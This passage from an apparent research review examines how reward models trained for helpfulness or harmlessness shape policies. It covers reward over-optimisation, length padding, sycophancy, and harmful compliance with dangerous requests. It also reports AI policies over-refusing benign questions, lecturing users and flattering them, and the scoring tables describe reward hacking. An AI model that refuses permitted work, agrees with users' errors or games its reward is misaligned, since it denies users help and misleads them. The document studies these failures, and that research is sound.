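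The new labels may not fully explain the drop in evasion, because the starting model changed too. The older type of policy started from a plain pretrained model, while the new one started from a model fine-tuned on replies that a helpful assistant had criticised and rewritten. These rewritten replies were rarely evasive, so fine-tuning on them could have reduced evasion even with the old labels.

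Over-training made some policies too harsh. It also produced a different kind of stock text, as some policies added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies to most red-teaming prompts. In one example, the user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The reply clearly rejects the idea, then adds the generic reassurance "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

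Bai and colleagues found several remedies by inspecting the output. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and used all 16 principles instead of one. They also trained on the labelling model's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing choices. When that model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% made the policy's replies less extreme. These remedies change the harmlessness labels, not the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

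### How reward models score a refusal

Published scores show more directly what a harmlessness reward favours. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compare ways of choosing which replies to label. They train policies on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and score the replies with the Beaver models.

When asked for the home address of a US senator, a Gemma-3-4B policy that declined scored −0.46 for helpfulness and 15.13 for harmlessness. Another policy that gave a purported address scored 9.63 and −30.25. The refusal scored 45 points higher on harmlessness and only 10 points lower on helpfulness, so its combined score is much higher even at equal weights.

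Two ways of declining are harder to compare. The table shows five requests to Llama-3.2-3B policies, and each pair of scores lists helpfulness first. The last column gives the helpfulness weight at which the two replies' weighted sums are equal, calculated from the printed scores.

| Request | Refusal with a reason | Reply with a safe alternative | Weight at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use insults against a political rival | −3.59 / 17.75 | 7.09 / 14.69 | 0.22 |
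| Improve a phishing website | −5.06 / 18.50 | 11.81 / 12.31 | 0.27 |
| Control people through psychological manipulation | −6.06 / 19.00 | 6.97 / 17.88 | 0.08 |
| Win trust through emotional manipulation | −3.88 / 20.62 | 4.84 / 14.19 | 0.42 |
| Obtain personal data from social media accounts | −6.72 / 20.38 | −0.14 / 16.25 | 0.39 |

Compared with the refusal, the safe alternative always gains more helpfulness than it loses in harmlessness. For the phishing request, it gains 16.87 points and loses 6.19. When harmlessness has all the weight, however, only the loss counts, so the refusal always scores higher. With β at 0.1, even the smallest gap in the table, 1.12 points, multiplies the odds of the refusal over the safe alternative by about 73,000. A very small helpfulness weight wouldn't reverse these results. In the invented cleaning-products example, a weight of 0.01 was enough to bring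 a refusal level with a better answer, but here the weight needed ranges from 0.08 to 0.42, ignoring the KL penalty.

In reply to the request about a political rival, the shortest refusal, "I can't help with that", scored only 5.75 for harmlessness, 12 points below the refusal with a reason and 9 below the safe alternative. A policy that fully optimised this reward would probably lecture the user on the harm involved instead of refusing in one line.

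Vu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their method, and a few pairs can't establish an average. Wording also affects the scores. Two refusals of the senator request scored 12.19 and 9.50 for harmlessness even though they end with the same sentence. That difference is bigger than the gap between the refusal and the alternative for the psychological manipulation request.

All the requests in the table are harmful, so declining them is reasonable. A more worrying case is a factual question about Silk Road, the online black market. An accurate answer scored −9.62 for harmlessness, and an answer with invented founders scored −7.41. Negative scores here mean harmful, so even a correct description of a well-known criminal case counts as harmful. Vu and colleagues print no refusal for this question, but every refusal they print for the other requests scored above 5. A similar score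 here would make refusing the highest-scoring reply when harmlessness has all the weight.

### Safety-only runs and partial removals

*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) studies models whose output passes through a separate safety classifier, or guard. In the run closest to giving harmlessness all the weight, an ablation trains existing chat models on the guard's feedback alone. Average harmfulness fell by 0.17 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 0.05 for Gemma-2-9B-it. Helpfulness on benign prompts rose for every model except the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, whose overall helpfulness fell by 0.73 points, or 34%.

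The larger models show that safety-only training doesn't have to make a model useless. They were already capable assistants, and a guard that classifies ordinary answers as safe doesn't train a policy to stop giving them. The comparison with a harmlessness reward is imperfect because the method aims to keep replies away from the guard's decision boundary, which may not be the same as making them as harmless as possible. It is also unclear from the small model's lower score whether it refused more or wrote worse answers.

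Other studies remove one reward and keep several. *COSMO-RL* (2025), which trains a model on images and text, found that removing the helpfulness reward made the model refuse less. Its acceptance of safe requests on one benchmark rose from 86.50 to 94.17, but it also completed more unsafe ones. Removing the reward for attending to the image made the model overly cautious. The reward labelled "helpful" apparently taught this model when to refuse, so a reward's name does not reliably indicate what removing it will do.

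*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It trains Qwen3-8B to use tools safely. Without the objective that discourages over-refusal, the model's task success rate on a test of tool use fell from 39.2% to 30.2%, while the attack success rate rose slightly, from 54.0% to 55.8%. This loss of usefulness without any gain in safety is the third sign of collapse. Both models come from the same training procedure, but the one trained without the over-refusal objective still had other objectives besides safety.

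### The choice of algorithm

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, report refusal rates on harmless questions, although their main policies combine helpfulness and harmlessness. For each quality, they train one model towards it and another away from it, then subtract the second model's parameters from the first's. They add the differences for both qualities to a base model. They do this with both proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference comparisons without one. They then use GPT-4o to measure how often each policy refuses benign factual questions.

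| Base model | Refusals with DPO | Refusals with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 82.5% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded soups with equal weights refused 18.9% of the questions and Safe RLHF refused 21.2%. Liang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning over-optimises the harmlessness reward. Average reward scores did not reveal the over-refusal. The PPO version of Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the DPO version for both helpfulness (2.47 against 2.00) and harmlessness (5.93 against 3.25), yet it refused seven times as many benign questions.

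The same method can add the harmlessness difference alone, which amounts to a corner policy. Liang and colleagues print one such model's advice to a pupil whom other children are mocking. It tells the pupil to keep their emotions in check and says that the other children's words don't define them. The answer is ordinary and relevant and shows no sign of collapse, though it is only one example.

### How refusals reach harmless questions

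A model can learn to refuse safe questions even if its training penalises only dangerous answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tunes models on toxic prompts paired with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B then resisted more than 90% of attacks, but the training also led to refusals of over 20% of prompts that merely looked toxic. The paper's explanation is that training on one prompt also changes the model's replies to other prompts, especially those it represents similarly. For instance, a question about killing a computer process might resemble one about killing a person closely enough that the model sometimes refuses it too.

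Adding harmless prompts reduces over-refusal, but how much depends on which prompts are used. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), combining harmful prompts with generic Alpaca instructions still produced strong over-refusal. Benign prompts with the same cues as the harmful ones kept refusals much lower while still improving safety. Bai and colleagues' 2022 partial fix, a larger share of helpfulness prompts, may therefore depend on whether those prompts include borderline cases.

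Reinforcement learning raises the same issue. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trains models to reason before they answer. It reports that training only on harmful prompts leads to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward. Adding harmless prompts with a separate reward improved the trade-off between safety and refusal, and adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without reducing safety. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, use a similar mixture for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to prevent "collapse into strict refusals". This is their reason for the design, which is weaker evidence than a measured refusal rate.

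Their reward design explains why they would expect such a collapse. On harmful prompts, an answer's safety score is 1 minus the highest harm score that a content classifier gives it. A refusal and a safe alternative should both score close to 1, so the safety score gives the model almost no incentive to offer the alternative instead of refusing. With a coefficient of 0.001, the KL penalty also does little to keep the model close to the starting model. Only the helpfulness reward, which applies to harmless prompts, penalises a policy that refuses everything. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise attributes over-refusal to a uniform safety objective and gives benign prompts a reward that also counts usefulness.

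*SafeSteer* (2026) steers a model so strongly towards safety that it refuses nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The steered model then serves as a teacher for a second model, which learns its safety behaviour without the over-refusal. Because the teacher's refusals come from steering and not from a reward, they show that a current model can refuse almost everything, but not that training for harmlessness alone would lead it to do so.

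### Objective or labels

The best evidence that labels matter comes from a change in Anthropic's instructions to its evaluators. In earlier comparisons, workers judged only which reply was more harmful or more harmless. When workers compared the finished policies for *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the older type of helpful-and-harmless policy received lower harmlessness ratings in the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming increasingly evasive, which its reward model, trained on the older labels, had probably encouraged. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Anthropic had also changed its supplier of crowdworkers.

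On balance, the evidence suggests that a harmlessness objective permits refusal but doesn't force it. If the labels record only whether a response is harmful, a refusal can at best score the same as another safe response. Refusals score higher when the labels or the reward model's errors favour them, as the Beaver scores do for all five requests in the table above. A cleaner test would train two policies from the same starting model, both for harmlessness alone, and change only the labelling instructions.

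Better labels also change what the harmlessness score measures. When evaluators prefer the more thoughtful of two harmless replies, the score includes part of what most people would call helpfulness, so a policy trained on that score alone may avoid empty refusals.

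## Experiments that train for helpfulness alone

Many ordinary RLHF runs already train for helpfulness alone, because they use a single reward meant to represent it. The resulting policies may increase their reward by writing more without adding useful content, become sycophantic and tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, or comply with harmful requests.

Length exploitation and sycophancy come from errors in the reward model, so a more accurate reward would reduce them. Harmful compliance can occur without any such error, because a high score for a clear answer to a dangerous request is correct if the objective leaves out harm. A more accurate helpfulness reward could therefore make harmful compliance worse.

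### When a rising score stops meaning better answers

Researchers need a separate measure of true quality to show that a policy is exploiting errors in its reward, but collecting enough human ratings is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model. This "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. In most experiments, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and used the gold model's scores to check whether the policy's replies had improved.

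Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The starting policy scores zero by definition. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Roughly, a describes how much optimizing the proxy's score improves real quality, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors come to outweigh that improvement.

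The second formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain disappears at e^(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far from the starting policy, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.4 for b, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20, and it drops below zero once the divergence passes 148. If b is 0.3, the peak rises to 3.09, at a divergence of 106. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a stayed about the same for all proxy sizes and b fell as the proxies grew, so larger reward models allowed more training before quality declined.

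Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it at up to 60,000. They found no equally clean rule for data size, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the decline also occurs in methods like DPO, which do not use reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. The second formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

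A helpfulness corner policy's position on this curve matters more than its weight. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 1 doubles that reward relative to the KL penalty, just as halving β would. The policy therefore tends to move further from its starting point, which improves its answers before the peak and worsens them after it. If the gold score falls below zero, the policy has become worse than its starting model at what its reward is meant to measure, which is the second sign of collapse.

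A stronger KL penalty can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, but it may not improve the gold score at a given distance. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on that distance, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. All their other reinforcement-learning runs had no explicit KL penalty, so those runs show the effect of a single reward with less restraint than usual.

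Another limitation is that the design measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people really want. If human raters reward flattery, a proxy that matches their preferences perfectly will reward it too.

### Length exploitation

Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate how the decline can happen. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that more text is always better, and the policy will eventually write answers longer than any in the data. They also report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

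In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three helpfulness datasets: human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes (Stack), and conversations with synthetic preferences (RLCD). To separate length from other improvements, they grouped replies by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. A gain within a bin can't come from replies shifting to longer bins.

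Another experiment replaced the learned reward with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which depends only on a reply's length and is highest when that length equals the target L. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models then compared each trained policy's replies with the starting model's.

| Dataset | Mean tokens before and after standard PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, standard PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
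|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the reward gain came from writing longer answers. The Stack figure is higher partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit. The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets, and on WebGPT it did so with answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those from standard PPO.

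Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%, so training for length must have changed the content as well. The KL penalty seems to matter, because without it the length-only policy for RLCD wrote 163 tokens on average instead of 98, and its win rate fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive text, so the policy gains length by writing more descriptive answers.

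One WebGPT question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it wrote seven sentences, covering discomfort, safety and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice. The trained model did better on another question, which asks which mixture a magnet can separate. It correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, though it added a muddled explanation, while the starting model chose paper and plastic cups. Both of the trained model's replies still address the question, so they look more like padding than full collapse.

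The human and synthetic labels favoured longer replies only slightly. Always choosing the longer reply would have matched 55.7% of the preferences for WebGPT, 59.6% for Stack and 63.1% for RLCD. The reward models amplified this weak pattern. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlations between length and reward were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most examples, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, followed length.

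A harmlessness reward, by contrast, had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO on that reward alone did not make replies longer. The replies did eventually "look strange", and Singhal and colleagues advise against optimising harmlessness on its own. They don't describe the strange replies, so this is only weak evidence of collapse.

Some newer reward models no longer favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. For each school mathematics problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct answer and with a verbose correct answer. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct answers 171 and the verbose correct answers 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

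All five models showed some length bias, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was verbose. Several newer models tended to make the opposite error, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. A policy trained with one of these newer models as its reward might therefore write too little.

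Other biases may matter more with current reward models. In the same study, all five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, so a policy trained on such a reward could learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

Training on a single helpfulness-type reward does not always make answers less reliable. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against a current reward model, the leading one in Fein and colleagues' tests. In the run with an unmodified reward and a KL coefficient of 0.02, the policy's stated confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. The policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions only when they added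 a length penalty.

### Sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of flattery in preference data before OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they examined 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted people's preferred reply in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

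With other features held equal, a reply was more likely to be preferred if it agreed with the user, and also if it was truthful. Agreement was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The data therefore favored both agreeing with users and correcting them, and which effect was stronger would depend on the question.

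Sharma and colleagues next tested cases where agreeing with the user directly conflicts with telling the truth. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they compared a convincing reply that agreed with the user with two truthful replies, one that only corrected the user and one that also explained the error.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. The comparison with explained corrections is the better test of sycophancy, because some of the preference for sycophantic replies over bare corrections may be a preference for detail, which the bare corrections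 lacked.

Human raters made similar mistakes. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one sycophantic and one truthful with an explanation. They tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so vanity can't explain their choices. They had trouble telling a good argument for a falsehood from a good argument for the truth. The sycophantic replies were also unusually persuasive, because Sharma and colleagues had used another reward model to select each one from 4,096 attempts.

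Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy, changing an answer to suit the user's opinion and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated the poetry mistakes more often, and its tendency to praise work more when the user liked it grew. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed too.

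These opposite results are compatible with the covariance rule because the two experiments used different models and prompts. Even when optimisation reduced sycophancy, a better reward could reduce it more. Sharma and colleagues took a model prompted to be sycophantic and chose the best of 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic when the Claude 2 reward model was used to choose, and about 25% when an ideal judge that always preferred the truth was used.

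The Claude 2 reward model was trained on AI judgements of harmlessness as well as for helpfulness, so the experiments show how one production reward affected sycophancy, but not what would happen if helpfulness had all the weight. The regression is closer to that case because it used only helpfulness data, but it involved no policy training.

Recent work suggests a smaller and less uniform effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Simply counting how often the more agreeable reply was preferred would include cases where the user was right as evidence of sycophancy.

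Training for "helpfulness" could also encourage flattery with one labeller and discourage it with another, even when both are given the same written principles. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), language models judged replies using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward fitted to the judgements of Gemma, Google's open model, still gave sycophancy a positive weight, while the weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

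### Harmful compliance

The clearest measurements of how a helpfulness reward handles dangerous requests come from reward models alone. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF. They used six base models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2 (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). They trained each base model on the helpfulness data alone, the harmlessness data alone, and both together, with three random seeds for each dataset.

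Every test in the table below consists of pairs of replies, so guessing would score 50%. In the adversarial versions of LLMBar, a test of whether replies follow instructions, the wrong reply is superficially attractive. The XSTest prompts in the last row sound alarming but are safe to answer. The scores are averages across models.

| Test | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
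| AlpacaEval, hard pairs | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar, ordinary | 61.4% | 44.4% | 57.2% |
| LLMBar, adversarial (similar instructions) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| LLMBar, adversarial (GPT-4 instructions) | 22.8% | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| LLMBar, adversarial (manual) | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
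| Answering safe XSTest prompts | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The helpfulness reward models scored the refusal of a dangerous request above the alternative only 0.2% of the time, which is too consistent to be noise. They had learned to score answers above refusals, and they did so even when answering was dangerous.

The harmlessness models made the reverse error, scoring the refusal higher about 94% of the time on safe XSTest prompts. The reward itself therefore favours refusing, at least for safe questions with alarming words, so over-refusal doesn't have to spread from dangerous prompts during policy training.

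Tanwar and Atanasova trained no policies, so their results don't show how often a policy would actually comply. The formula for the optimal policy gives a rough idea of how strongly training would favor compliance. When a prompt in Vu and colleagues' study asked for a senator's home address, the reply with a purported address scored about 10 points higher for helpfulness than the refusal. If those were the only two possible replies and the starting model refused 99.9% of the time, the optimal helpfulness policy would give an address about 96% of the time, even with β at 1, a fairly strong penalty. Real training might approach that rate very slowly, because the policy would rarely sample the reply with the address.

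Judged by the three signs of collapse, harmful compliance is usually specialisation rather than collapse. A policy that clearly answers a dangerous question is responding to the prompt, and its answer has the quality that the reward is meant to measure. The policy may do serious damage without producing degenerate text.

### Surface quality and the mixed reward model

The adversarial LLMBar results suggest that the helpfulness models often rewarded how a reply looked instead of whether it followed the instruction. They chose the right reply in only 21% to 24% of cases in the three versions shown, and in 41% in a fourth version with deliberately unhelpful replies written by GPT-4. A reward model that simply did not understand the instructions should score about 50%. These models did much worse, which means they had learned to reward features that were more typical of the wrong reply.

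Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to misleading replies. Another explanation is that the harmlessness models tended to score the less helpful-looking reply higher. This would help them when the more helpful-looking reply is wrong but hurt them when it is right, as on AlpacaEval, where they scored only 16% on the hard pairs. Reversing every judgement of the helpfulness models would give 76.5% on the LLMBar pairs with similar instructions, slightly better than the harmlessness models' 74.3%. The tests are therefore good evidence that the helpfulness models have a surface bias, but weak evidence that the harmlessness models could recognise better answers.

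The mixed models often did worse than the better specialist. On dangerous requests, they chose the refusal only 41.6% of the time, far less often than the harmlessness models did. On safe XSTest prompts, they trailed the helpfulness models by 27 percentage points. On the adversarial instruction tests, mixing brought almost no improvement over training on helpfulness alone. These results are discouraging for developers who hope to correct the faults of a helpfulness reward by adding harmlessness data.

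Tanwar and Atanasova also found that when at least one specialist was right, the mixed model was right an average of 57% of the time on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. The helpfulness figure may exaggerate the loss, because it treats every correct choice by the harmlessness model as a behaviour worth keeping, including those that came from scoring the less helpful-looking reply higher.

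Their study of the models' neurons gives a possible reason for the interference. They picked out the 10% of neurons most active on each type of data and found about 50% overlap between the two specialists, compared with 30% for random selections. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model reduced its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one specialist changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. When they copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model, the two specialists' activity tended to shift its harmlessness results in opposite directions, but this conflict was much weaker on helpfulness tests.

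Training on mixed data may reduce accuracy less in larger models. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF data was 6.0 points below the specialists' average at 135 million parameters, 4.0 points below at 360 million and 1.0 point below at 1.7 billion. The gap did not shrink steadily with size in the GPT-2 models. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that larger reward models handled mixed data better, so the results from these small models may overstate the loss in current models.

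MORLHF adds the scores of two separate reward models instead of mixing the data inside one. Separate models share no neurons, so training one cannot interfere with what the other learns. The weighted sum can still contain the errors of both. For example, if an attractive but wrong answer gets a higher helpfulness score than a correct one, and both get the same harmlessness score, a positive harmlessness weight will not change which answer scores higher overall.

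## Experiments that sweep the weight from one reward to the other

A weight sweep produces policies at several settings, from all the weight on one reward to all the weight on the other, and scores each policy on both rewards. It can show whether replies get worse gradually or only when one reward has all or nearly all the weight.

Published sweeps offer limited evidence about collapse. Some never give one reward all the weight, and most report average reward scores and print very few replies. The clearest damage from training on a single reward occurred in a mathematics task, where a model trained only to follow formatting instructions lost about half its accuracy or more. Average scores for one 2026 model suggest that it did not collapse when either helpfulness or harmlessness had all the weight.

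### How rewarded soups work

Rewarded soups, which Rame and colleagues published in June 2023, merge models that were each trained on one reward. If the two models have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the merged models are

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

for values of λ between 0 and 1. Developers test the merged models on validation prompts and keep the one that scores best on the user's preferred combination of rewards. Changing the combination later requires another test but no more training.

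The method depends on a condition called linear connectivity. For every λ and each reward R_k,

R_k(θ(λ)) ≥ (1 − λ)R_k(θ₁) + λR_k(θ₂).

The condition holds when a merged model scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the two original models' scores. Rame and colleagues attribute the method's success to starting both models from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close together. The condition fails for networks trained from scratch.

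Merging can't repair the corner policies, since they are the single-reward models themselves, but it can provide good policies nearby. Rame and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters. Moving a tenth of the way from the first reward's best parameters to the second's then loses 1% of the gap between the two models on the first reward and gains 19% of the gap on the second. The trade-off near the corners of the KL-penalised objective is similarly favourable.

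The same case shows that the mixing coefficient λ differs from a preference weight. If the second reward falls ten times as steeply as the first, a preference weight of 0.1 on the second reward corresponds to a λ of about 0.53. A "10% setting" in two papers may therefore refer to quite different policies.

### Summaries and images

Most of the language experiments compared two reward models on LLaMA-7B. For news summaries, one rewarded completeness and the other faithfulness to the article. Rame and colleagues compared soups with policies retrained at several weightings, using hypervolume, which summarizes the quality of a whole front in one number. Their version measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Merging did slightly worse than retraining on Reuters news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

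One set of printed summaries covers an article about vigilantes in Malawi who attacked suspected vampires. The completeness model wrote 24 words, including a mention of areas that the UN and the US embassy had declared off limits, before it ran out of space mid-sentence. The faithfulness model wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death."

The short summary contains little that a faithfulness scorer could penalise, just as a refusal contains little that a harmlessness scorer could. But the summary still depends on the article and appears to be faithful, so this is specialisation rather than collapse. The summaries also did not shrink steadily across the sweep, with 21 words at λ = 0.9 and 12 at λ = 0.8.

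These experiments couldn't have revealed much length exploitation, because the output limit was between 16 and 32 tokens. They also provide little evidence about refusals. One task used prompts from HH-RLHF, but all four of its reward models judged whether a reply was a good answer, and none scored harmlessness separately. Yang and colleagues later ran soups with separate helpfulness and harmlessness rewards as a baseline for Rewards-in-Context.

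The image experiments give more direct evidence about the corners. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.2-billion-parameter image generator on two rewards for visual appeal, called ava and cafe. Mixing 0.1 or 0.2 of the cafe model into the ava model improved the scores on both rewards, so the ava corner policy was not the best policy even for ava.

This meets the third sign of collapse, but the images may have been good. In the simplified quadratic case, no merged model can beat θ₁ on θ₁'s own reward, so the ava model had probably not reached the best possible ava score. Its training was brief. Rame and colleagues generated 10,000 images, discarded the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned 10% of the parameters on the rest. Averaging parameters can also reduce the random variation from individual training runs, whichever rewards the runs used. Merging two ava models trained with different random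 seeds would show how much of the gain came from averaging alone.

A third image reward, which measured whether an image was safe for work, is a closer parallel to harmlessness. Its scores tended to rise as image quality fell, because the detector flagged poor images less often. With this reward included, soups did worse than retraining on all three rewards together. Rame and colleagues expect merging to work less well when rewards strongly conflict, because the separately trained models end up further apart. This could weaken merged models in the middle of a helpfulness–harmlessness sweep, but it doesn't affect the single-reward models at the ends.

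### LambdaMix on helpfulness and harmlessness

LambdaMix trains its two adapters together. At each step, Karouzos and Aletras choose a preference weighting and use it to mix both the adapters and the rewards. The mixed model generates eight replies per prompt, and group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) updates the adapters by comparing each reply with the others to the same prompt. Training starts with equal weights and moves outwards to the corners, where one reward has all the weight. Each corner accounts for about a quarter of the 500 updates.

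Before adding the rewards, LambdaMix rescales each one so that its scores for the eight replies have the same spread. When harmlessness has all the weight, this could turn a reward model's slight and meaningless preference for refusals on safe questions into a strong training signal. If eight answers to a safe question score between 12.00 and 12.02, the rescaling gives that difference as much influence as a 20-point difference on a dangerous question. Karouzos and Aletras didn't test whether this happens, and rescaling improved the overall trade-off on all four of their models.

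They tested the models on 1,354 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts at eleven weightings and summarised the results with three measures:

- Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that the policies match or beat, counted from a fixed low reference point. Higher is better here, unlike in Rame and colleagues' version.
- Span is the difference between the highest and lowest average score on one reward across the sweep.
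- A reversal occurs when the weight on a reward rises by one step and the average score on that reward falls.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The specialists are separate models, each trained at one of five fixed weightings. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that rescales each reward separately, as LambdaMix does. The merged models combine the two GDPO corner specialists as in rewarded soups.

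| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Undominated policies | Reversals (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 10 of 11 | 1, 0 |
| Prompt conditioning | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 5 of 11 | 3, 2 |
| Merged corner specialists | 0.743 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 6 of 11 | 3, 1 |
| GDPO specialists | 0.741 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 3 of 5 | 1, 1 |
| GRPO specialists | 0.740 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 4 of 5 | 0, 1 |

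The equal-weight LambdaMix policy, which beat all ten specialists, averaged 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness. The equal-weight GDPO specialist scored 5.040 and 7.747.

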